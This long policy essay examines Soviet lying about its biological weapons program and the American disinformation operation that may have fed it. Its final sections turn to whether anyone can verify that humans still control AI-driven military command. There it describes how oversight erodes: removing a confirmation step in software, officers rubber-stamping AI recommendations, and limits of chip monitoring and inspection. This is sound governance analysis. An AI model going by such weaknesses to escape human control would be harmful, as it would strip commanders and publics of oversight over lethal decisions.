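On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow, saying their governments had information that the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons program. The Soviet government reacted within a day. The Kremlin papers point to 14 May as the date of the protest, although Leitenberg dates it to mid-March in his testimony.

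On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote to Gorbachev, who had asked him for an explanation. Zaikov admitted that a program existed, and even that by 1985 the military had developed 12 biological agents and the means of using them. But he left out parts of the program's history, included some false information and claimed the Americans were doing the same thing. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world, to each other and even to their president.

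Gorbachev was more than a victim of these lies. Leitenberg says the documents prove with "absolute certainty" that he knew about the illegal program and repeatedly denied it to Bush, Baker and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Hoffman is more cautious about the years before Zaikov's letter, when Gorbachev's part in the program is unclear. The Politburo had been discussing the subject since 1986, so Gorbachev probably knew something before the letter. From 15 May 1990 he certainly knew that the Western accusation was broadly true, although Zaikov had misled him about the details.

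Two days after the letter, Secretary of State James Baker drove with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to see the monastery at Zagorsk, a town near the Soviet military's main virus institute. In the car, with only their interpreters present, Baker gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew about the Soviet program. Shevardnadze replied that he did not think it could be true but would check.

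Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. Soviet officials met twice in Zaikov's office at the end of that month to draft an answer, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later alluded to the conversation in his memoirs and remarked that lying is always unproductive.

The officials who wrote and delivered these replies did not believe them. Kanatjan Alibekov, deputy director of Biopreparat, brought Karpov the written reply to the May protest. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibekov, who defected in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek, later called the document a lie from beginning to end.

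### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, British and American experts visited Soviet biological sites for the first time in January 1991. Their hosts lied about what they were seeing, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. The visits worked largely because Pasechnik, a defector, had already told Western governments what kind of program to look for. Without his account, the sites might have passed for an oddly secretive civilian industry. Peierls had likewise known what to look for when he read German physics.

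No agreed procedure had achieved anything comparable. During the Gorbachev years, the treaty's members exchanged written declarations, and the Soviet Union declared only a defensive program each time. The West learned what it did from an accident and from defectors. A treaty cannot bring about either one, and neither came quickly. Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

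Exposure did not end the program at once. American and British leaders and officials approached Moscow about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. They tried to settle the matter privately because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms, and because they feared weakening him while the Baltic republics were breaking away and hard-liners were gaining influence over him. Iklé had predicted in 1961 that democratic leaders would hesitate for reasons like these. A public accusation might have forced an earlier admission, but it might also have helped the officers who ran the program, whose minister joined a coup against Gorbachev in August 1991.

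The generals in charge outlasted him. In January 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik's defection, they advised Yeltsin to let the program continue.

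## Whether Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon, and whether that caused the buildup

The Soviet documents on the decision to expand the biological weapons program remain classified. According to Zilinskas, none of the officers who ran the program has spoken or written about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Historians therefore do not know how Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues interpreted Nixon's renunciation, or whether they gave it much thought.

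Accounts of the episode often merge the claim that people in the Soviet system disbelieved Nixon with the claim that the program grew because of their disbelief. There is good evidence of disbelief among Soviet weapons scientists, but much weaker evidence that anyone's disbelief caused the expansion. An official who thinks the enemy is cheating may also want a weapon for other reasons, and a scientist who needs money can warn of an American threat without believing in it.

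### Who disbelieved the renunciation

Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), Biopreparat's deputy director, visited the old American weapons sites in 1991. In an interview after he defected (PBS Frontline, *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*), he said that until that visit he had "strongly believed" the United States had an offensive program. He found the sites abandoned, and he knew that Soviet intelligence had no information about any others. When his superiors asked for a report, he wrote that there was no American program. He resigned his commission within two weeks.

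Alibek is not always a reliable witness. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) describes a talk at which Leitenberg warned that only some of what Alibek says is right. Alibek's story also flatters him, since it shows him as an honest man who changed his mind when he saw the facts. But other scientists from the program remember hearing the same thing about the Americans.

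All the scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend KGB briefings on the supposed American program. Leitenberg adds, in slides from the University of Maryland (2013), that the briefers never presented any evidence. Scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes knew about the 1972 treaty and heard that the Americans were breaking it. Those at Biopreparat say nobody told them about the treaty.

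Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Others may have had a personal reason to believe them, because an American program would have made their own work look like self-defense. They gave these interviews after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when they had even more reason to remember the threat as real.

The views of more senior people are harder to establish. Zilinskas writes that the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American forces. The General Staff passed them to the Politburo and so obtained money for the weapons it wanted. A Politburo member who suspected exaggeration had no other source to check the figures against.

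Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and GRU must have known that the American program had ended, because they could read the raw intelligence and did not have to share it. This is plausible, because their own services never located a secret American program. But he infers it without a document or a witness to confirm it. The raw intelligence of 1970 and 1971 also included reports, planted by the United States government, that the American program was continuing.

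Soviet officials could dismiss even the closure of Fort Detrick by saying that Washington had moved the weapons work from government laboratories to universities and private companies. Visiting a closed laboratory could not disprove this. The Soviet Union itself did something similar when it put weapons work into Biopreparat, and Wellerstein says that Soviet officials were convinced the Americans were cheating because they would have cheated in the same position.

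### The American deception operation

During the 1960s the FBI and the US Army ran operations to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. The best known involved Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant. In 1959 the FBI arranged for him to meet a Soviet naval attaché. He pretended to spy for the Soviet Union for about two decades and passed on false information about nerve gas, which the Army hoped would lead Soviet chemists into fruitless research.

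According to Leitenberg, the disinformation about biological weapons began around 1965. The Soviet Union knew that the Americans were testing these weapons in the Pacific, and the FBI and the Army wanted to mislead it about which biological agents they had chosen. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer whom the FBI called Tophat. Blakemore describes him as the most trusted American source on the Soviet military for nearly 25 years. His GRU superiors would have taken his reports as the work of one of their own officers.

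This was ordinary wartime-style deception, and it may have wasted some Soviet effort. But after November 1969, the operation's managers added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. In their 2012 history, which FAS summarizes, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States".

No other agency knew what the FBI and the Army were doing. Kissinger chaired the interagency committee that was supposed to oversee covert operations, but some FBI operations fell outside its authority. In February 1970, while another part of the government was telling the Soviet Union that Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons was false, he gave up toxins too, partly because keeping them would have made foreigners doubt that promise.

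According to the University of Maryland slides, the FBI eventually described the operation to a group at the State Department. The first treaty limiting nuclear missiles was then nearing completion. One person at the briefing saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council, which informed the CIA. Leitenberg's two accounts differ slightly on when this happened. In his congressional testimony, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation early in 1971, while in the slides, the FBI gave its briefing in the middle of the year. In both, the operation had stopped by mid-1971, well before governments signed the biological weapons treaty in April 1972.

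It is not clear how anyone could have undone the damage. If the FBI stopped sending reports, the last thing Moscow heard was that the Americans were cheating. If it sent a correction, it might have exposed Polyakov, and Soviet analysts might have thought the correction was the lie. Leitenberg does not know whether the FBI stopped or sent a correction. The American government seems to have forgotten the episode until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected and said something that led the CIA to investigate what the Soviets had thought after 1969.

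### Whether the deception encouraged the Soviet program

Raymond Garthoff, the former intelligence analyst, brought the operation to wider attention. The question in the subheading of his *Polyakov's Run* (2000) is whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". He noted that Soviet leaders intensified their biological work in January 1973, after receiving the false reports.

A stronger version of the argument circulated the next year. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's account of a March 2001 conference at Princeton where Garthoff spoke. According to the newsletter, the deception may have led Moscow to believe that the United States was violating the Biological Weapons Convention and so encouraged it to do the same. This account is third-hand and mixes up the biological deception with Cassidy's work on nerve gas. Its dates are also wrong, because the operation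 ended before the Convention existed. In 1971 the FBI could have led Soviet officials to believe that Americans cheat in general, but not that they were violating this treaty.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas make the narrower claim in their history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, in a passage quoted by the Bangor Daily News. The newspaper puts it more firmly, reporting that Soviet officials appear, at a minimum, to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because of the deception. According to the FAS summary, the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Two years after the book came out, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty on a massive scale.

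These statements are less contradictory than they look. False information about one agent could have led Soviet officials to produce more of that agent even if they had already decided to expand the whole program. But the Soviet Union had been working on anthrax since 1928, so it did not need Polyakov to suggest anthrax.

Timing matters too, and the proposed dates for the Soviet decision cover about four years:

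- If the leadership decided before Nixon's announcement, which Zilinskas's range of 1969 to 1971 allows, the false claim about a continuing program cannot have influenced it.
- If it decided in 1970 or early 1971, the false reports were arriving while officials deliberated.
- If it decided at the end of 1971, as Leitenberg has it, the reports had stopped about six months earlier, but Soviet officials may still have believed them.
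- By January 1973, Garthoff's date, the reports were at least a year and a half old, and the leadership may only have been adding to a program it had already approved.

Leitenberg bases his conclusion on the available Politburo documents and on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists. None of the people he interviewed had heard of the deception. The documents do not mention it, and no one recalls it appearing in the papers that led to the decision.

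This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the Central Committee documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, and most of the people he interviewed were not the intelligence officers who would have received Polyakov's reports. If the deception worked, the people it fooled would not have known they were deceived. They would remember only believing that the Americans had a secret program, as many Soviet scientists do.

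Polyakov's reports could have helped the Soviet program grow in the early 1970s, but they did not keep it going at the end. By the time the Soviet Union executed him in 1988, its intelligence services had good reason to discount what he had told them, including the claim about the American program, yet the generals went on defending their own program until 1992. If Epstein was right that the KGB controlled Polyakov all along, Moscow would have recognized the claim as an American invention from the start.

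### Ovchinnikov and the rescue of Soviet biology

Many former weapons scientists credit or blame the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov for the buildup. Soviet genetics was weak in the late 1960s. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin had favored, had attacked the field for years and ruined the careers of many geneticists. Meanwhile, biologists abroad were learning to isolate individual genes. A Soviet scientist whom Zilinskas quotes remembered being struck by one such result, published in Nature on 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement, and by news that Congress had voted $10 million for genetics. This publicly reported American research worried the scientist.

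Ovchinnikov joined the Communist Party in 1962, at 28, and rose unusually fast. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, and soon afterwards was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. A former student said Ovchinnikov impressed Brezhnev with his imagination and knowledge.

According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 saying that the country needed to apply modern biotechnology to weapons. He called for a long and expensive effort like the one that had produced the Soviet atomic bomb. The University of Maryland slides date the memorandum to 1971 and name three other scientists along with him. If the memorandum prompted the decision to expand the program, the leadership must have made that decision after Nixon's announcement.

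Pasechnik never read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends at the Academy. At least one detail in his account is doubtful. He said Ovchinnikov's model was a 1938 letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons, but scientists discovered nuclear fission only at the very end of that year.

Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons, but wanted influence and money to distribute to Soviet biology. People attribute to him, perhaps wrongly, the remark that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, accepts this explanation, writing that enterprising biologists used military interest to obtain funding. But Carus is reviewing Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, so is not an independent source. The best support from elsewhere comes from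 a recent director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who said that Ovchinnikov had convinced the country's leaders. The director was praising Ovchinnikov, however, and described the subject as "biosecurity".

Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably warned the Soviet leaders that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Leaders who doubted Nixon would have been easier to persuade, but the warning did not depend on a secret American program. Ovchinnikov needed only to say, truthfully, that the Americans were far ahead in biology and might one day reverse Nixon's decision.

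### Smirnov and the doubters in the Defense Ministry

Ovchinnikov could interest Brezhnev in biotechnology, but the General Staff decided which weapons the armed forces would have. Ovchinnikov's ally there was Yefim Smirnov, a doctor and general who had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War. Smirnov, whom Domaradskij called "our apologist for biological warfare", directed the biological weapons program from 1954 until he retired in 1985.

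By the late 1960s, a faction in the Defense Ministry saw no further need for Smirnov's program. According to Zilinskas, Nixon's decision might have strengthened this faction, because the Americans too had concluded that biological weapons lacked military usefulness. Smirnov therefore had a good reason to persuade his colleagues that Nixon was lying.

Zilinskas infers that Smirnov probably told them the Pentagon had hidden its program in companies and universities. Smirnov could have cited American publications as evidence. In 1970, a journal of the U.S. Army's staff college ran a lead article called "Ethnic Weapons", in which a doctor speculated about weapons that would harm some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers may well have assumed the same about the American article.

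The FBI's deception is more likely to have mattered here than in Brezhnev's office. Smirnov already wanted biological weapons, but a GRU report of a continuing American program would have given him an answer to colleagues who cited Nixon's decision against him, and they would have struggled to disprove it. No document shows that he used such a report. If he did, that would explain how the deception could have helped the program without changing any decision-maker's mind, and why so few people remember hearing of it.

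It is unclear how enthusiastic the military was. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff probably did not oppose acquiring new weapons through biotechnology. Leitenberg writes in the slides that the Defense Ministry was "not enthused" by the decision and partly kept to its older methods. If Leitenberg is right, scientists and a few officials pushed the new program on a military that had not asked for it, which makes fear of a secret American program a less likely motive.

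### The American lead, China and Brezhnev's inattention

Soviet commanders had other worries besides a secret American program. In interviews from the early 1990s, former military planners said Soviet leaders felt inferior to the United States in strategic weapons and were determined to catch up. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* refers to a "strategic inferiority complex". Soviet planners tended to copy American technology even when they could not say exactly how they would use it.

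This habit could explain why the military accepted Ovchinnikov's idea. But about nine-tenths of what the planners said concerned nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" does not appear in the two volumes that came out of the interviews. He attributes the omission to secrecy, and he may be right, but he is still applying a pattern from missiles to a program that the planners did not discuss.

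China was a more immediate danger. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet officials began asking foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. One Soviet general recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists whom the weapons were meant to be used against, a significant proportion said China, whose army could draw on a much larger population.

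None of those scientists had clearance to see war plans. Leitenberg seems less convinced, and at the talk Wellerstein attended he said the Soviets apparently did not have the Chinese in mind. The border crisis fits the timing of the decision well, but it does not explain why the program kept growing. By the late 1970s the General Staff was confident it was stronger than China.

Brezhnev asked few questions. Zilinskas relies here on Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, who said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about war and trembled when he had to make a decision about nuclear weapons in an exercise. Brezhnev left military matters to the defense minister. Once officials understood that he favored biotechnology, they had little reason to object.

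Brezhnev may also have wanted to reassure hard-liners as he improved relations with the United States. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" even as they continued large military programs. A secret weapons program fitted this policy whether or not the Americans were still developing biological weapons at Fort Detrick.

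Historians are not certain who made the decision. In one passage Zilinskas concludes that the Politburo delegated it to the Defense Ministry, and in another he writes that the Politburo itself decided. Leitenberg says that the Central Committee approved it. These three accounts may describe the same event, since Brezhnev's known preference could settle a question in the Soviet system.

### Testing Meselson's three explanations

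Meselson told PBS that he could imagine three reasons for the Soviet response to the renunciation. He stressed that he was speculating.

Soviet leaders may have suspected a trick. The United States had already developed and tested its weapons, so by stopping in 1969 it could hope to freeze the Soviet Union in an inferior position. Leaders who suspected this could still have believed that Nixon destroyed his stocks, since the Americans would still know how to make more. We would expect such leaders to hurry to catch up, search hard for signs of American cheating, and relax as the years passed without any.

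Soviet leaders did hurry to build up their program. According to Meselson, Moscow acknowledged in a 1992 declaration that it had known it was far behind the Americans in 1969. But twenty years without finding an American program had no visible effect on the Soviet one. Alibek recalls that before the 1991 visit to the United States, the general in charge, Valentin Yevstigneyev, told subordinates on the delegation that they would lose their jobs if they did not find evidence of an offensive program. This suggests that he needed an American threat to justify his budget. The leaders of 1971 may have been more sincere in suspecting a trick, but that suspicion cannot explain the program's later years.

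Meselson's second possibility is that the Soviets believed Nixon but wanted a hedge against weaknesses elsewhere in their armed forces. If so, one would expect them to have built standby plants, which they did. One would also expect the military to have decided what the weapons would do and made sure they could reach their targets, but the evidence for this is poor. The weapons could not reach most of the United States, apparently none were for battlefield use, and after years of interviews Leitenberg still could not say what they were for. Carus warns against making too much of this, because he finds it hard to believe that such a huge program had such limited weapons and suspects that historians have not found them all.

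A more cynical version of the hedge is that Soviet leaders saw the renunciation as an opportunity. Leitenberg's slides cite Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, as evidence of outright deception by the foreign and defense ministries. On this view, Soviet leaders signed the treaty because they expected the Americans to obey it. If Shevchenko was right, the program grew partly because important people believed Nixon, contrary to the usual account that disbelief drove the buildup.

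Meselson is most drawn to the explanation that the program got out of control. Only a small part of the government knew about it, and it continued without high-level review, as the American program had for 15 years before Nixon ordered one. This would explain why the Soviet program of the 1980s had many laboratories and no clear purpose, and why its managers resisted anyone who tried to stop them. Leitenberg writes that by Gorbachev's time only four of the country's leaders knew everything about the program, and that the military kept postponing the destruction of its stocks.

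The idea of a bureaucracy run amok explains the beginning of the buildup less well. Somebody at the top approved the expansion, and according to the director of Ovchinnikov's institute, the party and government issued further decrees in 1981 and 1985. Wellerstein finds the runaway bureaucracy the most amusing explanation but doubts that it holds up. The leadership seems to have approved the program several times without asking whether the country needed it. American officials had to answer that question about their own program during Nixon's review, and most concluded that it was not needed.

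A few well-placed men wanted the program for their own reasons, and Brezhnev's government rarely refused the military anything. Disbelief in Nixon probably made it easier for them to get the program, but trust in him probably would not have stopped them. The American lead in biology, the tension with China and Ovchinnikov's need for money would all have remained, and a leader who was sure the Americans had disarmed could have seen a chance to get ahead.

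### Documents that would settle the matter

The most useful document would be Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the Central Committee, together with the General Staff's comments on it. If Ovchinnikov cited a secret American program as a reason for the expansion, disbelief was at least part of the official case. If he cited only the general American lead in genetics, the renunciation probably mattered little. The exact date of the secret 1971 edict, along with its supporting papers, would show whether the leadership acted before, during or after the American deception.

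Even these papers might record only what officials thought would persuade their superiors. Historians would need the GRU's files from 1970 and 1971 to learn what the officials believed. GRU analysts must have graded Polyakov's reports for reliability, and a note in which one of them doubted the claim about a secret American program would support Zilinskas's view that senior intelligence officers knew it was false. The files would also show whether the reports reached Smirnov. Russia keeps these archives closed and, according to FAS, has made it a crime to reveal information about the old Soviet program.

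The U.S. government could release papers of its own. The FBI and the Army presumably kept copies of what they gave Polyakov to pass on, and of any message they sent when they stopped. After Pasechnik defected, the CIA produced a study titled "What did the Soviets think after 1969?"

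## Whether outsiders can tell if humans still decide in military command

The Soviet biological weapons program had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff, yet Western governments had no detailed account of it until a scientist defected in 1989. A military might be able to hand decisions to AI just by changing software it already uses, without building any new sites. Most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control, but the promises cover different things, and the most demanding ones are the hardest to check.

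### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the fullest pledge in July 2022. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made a shorter statement, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

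The shorter 2024 text leaves out the word "informing", which appears in the 2022 text. The 2022 text requires a human to be involved when a warning system turns radar and satellite data into a report that missiles are coming. Under the 2024 text, a president could order a strike because of a report that no person had checked and still keep the pledge.

The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by seven nuclear-armed states, but none by Israel or North Korea.

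| State | Where it made the statement | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions |
| Russia | Report on the same treaty, 2026 | human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |
| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
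| Britain | Defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper of July 2022, cited again in its 2026 report | the same words as Britain and the United States |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution of 2024 | supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use |

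The American promise has remained in place through a change of president. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack only targets that the human has selected and authorized. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon does not need permission to begin one.

In December 2024, Russia told the United Nations that it regarded human control as an important constraint on military AI, but it opposed putting phrases like "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection has merit, whatever Russia's motives. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as other phrases in use, and nobody has settled how they differ. Russia's first statement like the Western one on nuclear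 decisions appears to have come only in its 2026 report, according to Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*. The passage translated there refers to "technological progress" and does not mention AI.

The nuclear powers are much less willing to let others hold them to these words. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control over nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to implement this and voluntarily tell other countries about them. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.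 China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

These governments voted against a demand for something most of them say they already do. The United States said it opposed a broader resolution on military AI that autumn because it risked "creating a global governance regime" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The same worry probably lay behind the nuclear vote, since a state can reinterpret a promise it worded itself more easily than one it has to report on.

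The 2026 review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes had already worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts.

### The Shenzhen understanding

The newest promise is also the broadest, since the Biden statement covered only nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

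Bessent's exact words are less reassuring. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. As he words it, the AI makes the decision with some unspecified human involvement, and minor actions may need no human at all. It would be unfair to read a television interview like a treaty, but there is little else to go on, because neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

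In July the Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of keeping humans in command. Two months later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), which would be a natural place to start such talks.

### What governments have promised about other weapons

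For conventional forces, the main American text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomous weapons. It requires engineers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. If an officer has the chance to exercise judgment but doesn't, that does not make the design unlawful. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out software that only recommends targets to a commander.

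The directive's 2023 wording may already be out of date. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. He asks how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment.

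A draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But the bill does not explain what the human judgment would consist of, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it.

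The United States has also led a political declaration on the military use of AI, but it is not a treaty. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre count it among several American policy statements that will not constrain other countries but may influence how they think about the technology.

A binding treaty is at least two years away. UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks run by consensus, like those on the Biological Weapons Convention, so a single country can block them.

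### What a rival would have to see

Suppose a military's command system gathers reports from sensors, ranks possible targets, recommends an attack, waits for an officer to confirm and then sends the order. The military could delegate the decision to the system by removing the confirmation step, without changing the sensors, computers, staff or building. Biological weapons work was hard to distinguish from vaccine research, but a weapons plant still had to make something that a vaccine plant did not.

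Outsiders can also learn little from a military's computers about whether humans still decide. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, but Lamberth and Scharre note that using a finished model generally takes much less computing. A large military network might still need many computers, but it needs them anyway for permitted work.

Observers would also have less warning if a government broke a pledge to keep humans in command. The Soviet standby plants would have needed up to a year after the order to produce weapons on a large scale, which gave the West some chance of noticing. A government could sincerely keep its pledge for twenty years, then change the setting that keeps humans in command in the first hour of a war. Earlier inspections would have found no violation because none had yet occurred.

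The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that the hope of strategic advantage may lead states to integrate AI more deeply into nuclear command even as they discuss keeping humans involved. Fujimoto and Benz write that defense contractors have already built command software for conventional forces that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes how to carry out attacks.

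### Approval without judgment

A state can delegate a military decision to a machine while keeping an officer in place, by giving him too little time or information to disagree.

An officer who received 120 recommendations in an hour would have 30 seconds for each, which he would spend reading a summary written by the AI system. He would have to justify any rejection to a superior who believes the system is usually right, but if he approved a recommendation that turned out badly, he would have followed procedure, so he would soon approve nearly everything. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly listed two causes of this problem among its concerns: less time to respond, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own.

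That officer is "in the loop" by the Pentagon's old definition, because the weapon cannot fire without him. His role would also satisfy Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, since he is involved. It is unclear whether it satisfies the 2022 pledge, because the three governments did not define "involvement".

Even complete records might not show whether humans still decide. If an officer approves 99 of a system's 100 recommendations, he may have stopped thinking, or the system may be very good and he may have checked each one. A government that expected an audit could tell its officers to reject a few. The best test would be to insert some plainly wrong recommendations and count how many the officers catch. A military could and should do this to its own staff, but it is hard to imagine Beijing letting American inspectors feed false targets to Chinese commanders, or Washington letting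 Chinese inspectors do the same to American ones.

Nuclear decisions are a somewhat better case. There would be very few of them, and the president or party leader who makes them has advisers. But he might have only minutes to decide, and if AI has produced the warning, the map and the list of options, his independence is mostly formal. This is why the word "informing" matters so much in the 2022 text, and why that text is so hard to verify. An outsider can learn from a country's published doctrine who has the legal authority to order a launch, but he would need to watch the whole warning system at work to learn whether people checked the information behind the order.

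A government may not even know that it has delegated military decisions to AI. Soviet leaders knew about their weapons program because they had approved it, but a military can gradually let AI decide as its officers get used to good recommendations, without anyone ordering the change. No document would then record the violation, and the head of state could honestly deny it.

### Inspections and physical limits

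Governments rarely agree to let others check on them, so the lack of checks on the AI pledges is not unusual. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight of any kind. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

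Lamberth and Scharre still think arms control is possible for some military AI, and they discuss several ways to verify it. The most direct is inspection, in which outsiders examine a state's military systems and software. This runs into the conflict between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. Lamberth and Scharre note that software adds another difficulty, because a state can update it after the inspectors leave.

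One proposed remedy is for inspectors to attach devices that monitor the software continuously and raise an alarm if it changes. But armies also update software for innocent reasons, and an update on the eve of a conflict might look like a violation and make the crisis worse. Another proposal is for engineers to fix the permitted behavior in hardware, such as a memory chip that nobody can rewrite.

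The hardware idea is the more promising way to keep humans in command. If a launch order could pass only through a circuit that a person has to close by hand, nobody could remove the human with a few lines of code. Inspectors would have to confirm that no second circuit bypassed the first, which is difficult, but they would at least be examining physical objects. Such a circuit would ensure that a person took part in carrying out an order, but it could not show that he had thought about what he was doing.

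States could also limit things that outsiders can see. If they feared swarms of small drones that choose their own targets, they could ban all small armed drones instead of trying to tell which ones have that ability. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. Nixon's decision on toxins followed similar reasoning. This approach requires states to give up useful weapons along with the objectionable ones, but it would make some promises about conventional weapons believable.

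In military command, the concern is a program on a computer, and no military will give up computers in headquarters. Lamberth and Scharre also consider rules for visible behavior, such as how an unmanned warship should act near other ships. They concede that such rules would not work for nuclear command, where an adversary probably could not observe a restriction on AI.

### Monitoring the chips

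The most developed proposals concern computing hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts:

1. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips have done.
2. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept their data and compare it with what the operator declared.
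3. Sensors could measure signs such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.
4. Whistleblower programs could encourage staff to report violations confidentially.
5. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Each country's intelligence services could keep watching the others.

Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of chips for months, mainly training the most advanced models and releasing them to very large numbers of users. The first three layers might one day establish that a country had trained no model above a certain size, or had tested a model before releasing it. However, much of the equipment does not yet exist or has not been tried against someone determined to cheat.

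Devices that monitor AI chips would reveal much less about who makes military decisions than about how AI is trained. A command system might run on too few chips to come under the rules. Even if it ran in a monitored data center, the devices could at best identify which model was running and what it recommended. They could not show whether a general weighed the recommendation or merely signed it. A country could comply fully with a treaty on training AI and then put the resulting model in charge of its army.

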